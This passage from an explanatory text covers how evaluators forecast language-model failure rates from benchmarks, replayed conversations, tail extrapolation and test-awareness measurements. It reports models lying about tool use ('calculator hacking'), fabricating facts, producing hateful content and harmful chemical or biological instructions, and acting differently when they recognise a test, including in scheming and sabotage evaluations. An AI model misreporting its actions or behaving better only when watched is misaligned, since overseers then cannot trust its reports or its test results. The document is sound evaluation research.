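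The range then has an 80 percent probability, but only if the owner's forecasts remain as accurate as they were. Data from nine Decembers without a fraud wave also can't show how bad one could be, so a limit on the fraud rate would have to come from another source.

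## Test prompts and the real use of language models

Thomas and colleagues could forecast scores because each of their datasets contained one kind of task, such as sorting patents. People use language models for almost any task they can put into text, so an evaluator who wants to know how often a model will fail in use first has to find out what people ask it to do.

The real use of language models is hard to describe with a few parameters. A doctor either orders a lactate test or doesn't, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts. What people ask also changes for reasons other than the drift over time described earlier. New users bring new requests, and attackers reword theirs until one works. Conversations also get longer, and a single coding task can now involve hundreds of steps.

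Giving a model new tools makes new failures possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking". No set of prompts could have revealed this behavior in a model without a browser.

The model's own abilities change its use too. If a new language model can repair whole programs, people will start giving it whole programs.

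### Safety benchmarks and ordinary conversations

Developers often use a fixed list of harmful requests to test whether a model refuses them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two such lists, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with language models.

She used two measures of similarity. The first, TF-IDF, turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word, and gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts. Two prompts with no words in common have a similarity of zero. The second uses a neural network to turn each prompt into numbers that reflect its meaning, so that "doctor" and "physician" count as similar. On both measures, identical prompts normally score 1.

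| Comparison | TF-IDF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because cooking questions would also resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur also measured the distances between whole collections and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. She describes the two benchmarks as partly redundant, which doesn't fit these distances well.

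More importantly, Kaur concludes that, however similarity is measured, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the distribution of test prompts to that of real use. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request made in a single sentence but complies after a long conversation. It would pass AdvBench without a failure, whether such conversations were 1 percent or 90 percent of its use.

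The evaluator could assume a limit on the weights, as in the sepsis study. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most k times the test failure rate. With no failures on 520 independent prompts, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the test failure rate is below 0.57 percent. If k is 10, the upper bound for real use is 5.7 percent. If people use the model in a way that the test leaves out, k is infinite and this method gives no bound.

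Even the 0.57 percent is probably too low, because benchmark prompts are often paraphrases of one another. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones.

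The comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur points out that a list of harmful requests could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The low similarity is therefore a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a failure rate for ordinary users, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of resistance to attack.

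### A robustness set over types of use

Although evaluators can't list every prompt, they can sort requests into a few types and let the proportions change. Here is an invented example with three types:

| Type of use | Failure rate | Share today | Contribution today | Share next year | Contribution next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Long conversations | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
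| Tasks with tools | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.50% |
| All use | | 100% | 0.23% | 100% | 0.86% |

The overall failure rate almost quadruples, although the model is no worse at anything. If L is the share of long conversations and T the share of tasks with tools, the rate is

0.1% + 0.9% × L + 4.9% × T

Suppose the developer promises a failure rate below 1 percent and expects L to reach at most 30 percent. The promise then holds as long as T stays below 12.9 percent.

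The evaluator should test each type separately, then combine the results. A random sample of 1,000 requests from today's use would contain only about ten tasks with tools, the riskiest type of use. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten would fail, which would make this type look safe.

This set leaves out new types of use. If 5 percent of next year's requests are of a kind nobody has tested, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.82 to 5.82 percent.

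It also assumes that the failure rate within each type stays the same. If tasks with tools become longer and their failure rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, next year's overall rate will be 1.86 percent instead of 0.86 percent. An evaluator who tracks only the proportions would miss this increase. The set could include this change by giving each failure rate its own parameter.

A new model changes both the proportions and the failure rates. Suppose it halves the failure rate for every type of use, and people respond by giving it harder work, so that next year's proportions apply. Its overall failure rate would then be 0.43 percent, nearly twice the old model's 0.23 percent, even though it did better in every test.

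### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can avoid defining types by taking a random sample of its conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI cut off each conversation after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of how often the new model will fail that way.

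One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its forecasts with what happened after the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the results, although they had improved the method after that model's release.

The main baseline was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of the prompts about extremism, so the test couldn't detect a change in either direction.

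Williams and colleagues also report the rates themselves. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

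Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so forecasts can correlate well by getting the order right, even if each one is wrong. The forecast for calculator hacking, for example, was 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

The forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, the simple method that did well on the dated test items. Replaying conversations was closer than this method for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Replaying is most useful when rates have changed, which a developer can't know in advance.

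To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. Any difference from its real failure rate could then only come from the imitation of the ChatGPT system, including its tools. They switched to the older conversations to measure the effect of the change in use. The imitation caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

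This is a rare measurement of how much a shift in real use matters, and the effect was fairly small. But GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 closely, and the researchers warn against assuming the effect would be as small for a model with substantially new abilities. The data also exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where use may have changed more.

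Outside evaluators don't have access to such conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used about 100,000 of these conversations to predict failure rates to within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data two to three years out of date.

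The method did much worse on six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other failures. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight failures that includes these six. It is still plausible that the method did worse because the sample contained few such tasks, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. In the example with three types of use, WildChat would have many short chats and hardly any tasks with tools.

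### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A model that answers billions of requests would still produce it hundreds of times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test prompt by estimating the probability of a harmful answer. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, a single trial would almost certainly count as a pass, but the probability of 0.01 percent shows that the prompt can still produce a harmful answer.

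They then look at how the probability rises among the most dangerous prompts. If p is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their formula is

−ln(−ln p) = a + b × ln n

The evaluator estimates a and b from the ten most dangerous test prompts and extends the line to larger values of n. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01 percent, which is 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent, which is 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter each time n grows tenfold:

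| Prompts | Probability for the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's models from 2024, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error on the logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

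Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The total risk can be high even if the risk from each prompt is low. If each of 100,000 requests independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

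All these forecasts assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new ways. An evaluator could partly allow for this by making a separate forecast for each type of use. If tasks with tools grow from 1 to 10 percent of a million requests, their number rises from 10,000 to 100,000. If the table above described such tasks, the highest forecast probability would rise from 0.56 to 2.1 percent. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and it would still omit types of use that don't exist yet.

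### When a model recognises a test

Even a test with the right mix of requests can be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) points out that benchmarks rest on the assumption that a model's behaviour in a test is informative about its behaviour in use.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1 percent of the requests it classifies as tests and on 1 percent of all others. If it classifies 99 percent of the test prompts as tests, its measured failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.11%. If it also classifies 5 percent of real requests as tests, its failure rate in use is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.96%, almost nine times as high. Adding more test prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct the underestimate. Reweighting could in principle, but would have to rely on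 the 1 percent of test prompts that the model didn't classify as tests.

Williams and colleagues recently measured similar recognition rates. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of the real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write the answer to a file called solution.py.

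This measures what the model can recognise when asked, but the model may not consider the question unprompted. In the same study, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real conversations using the internal activity of each of six open models. Yet at least 93.9 percent of the models' answers to test questions about honesty contained no sign that they had noticed the test.

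It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse more often in runs where their reasoning mentions a possible test, which would make them look safer than they are. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that added such remarks to a model's reasoning or removed them. In one study, this changed how often models acted covertly, while in another it had at most a small effect on open models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

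Evaluators already have to qualify their results for this reason. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two of Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

Replayed conversations rarely look like tests to a model, because real users wrote them. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12 percent of them as tests, about the same as for real use. Tasks with tools are harder to imitate. The evaluator can't let an unreleased model change real files or send real messages, so the study had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator could also consult a copy of the code,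 the original run, past tool responses and read-only network services, the judge was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

A new type of use, however, has no past conversations to replay or original runs to consult. The evaluator has to write the requests and invent the surroundings, which makes the result easier for a model to recognise as a test. A developer could first release the model to a small group of users and replay their conversations, provided those users resemble later users.
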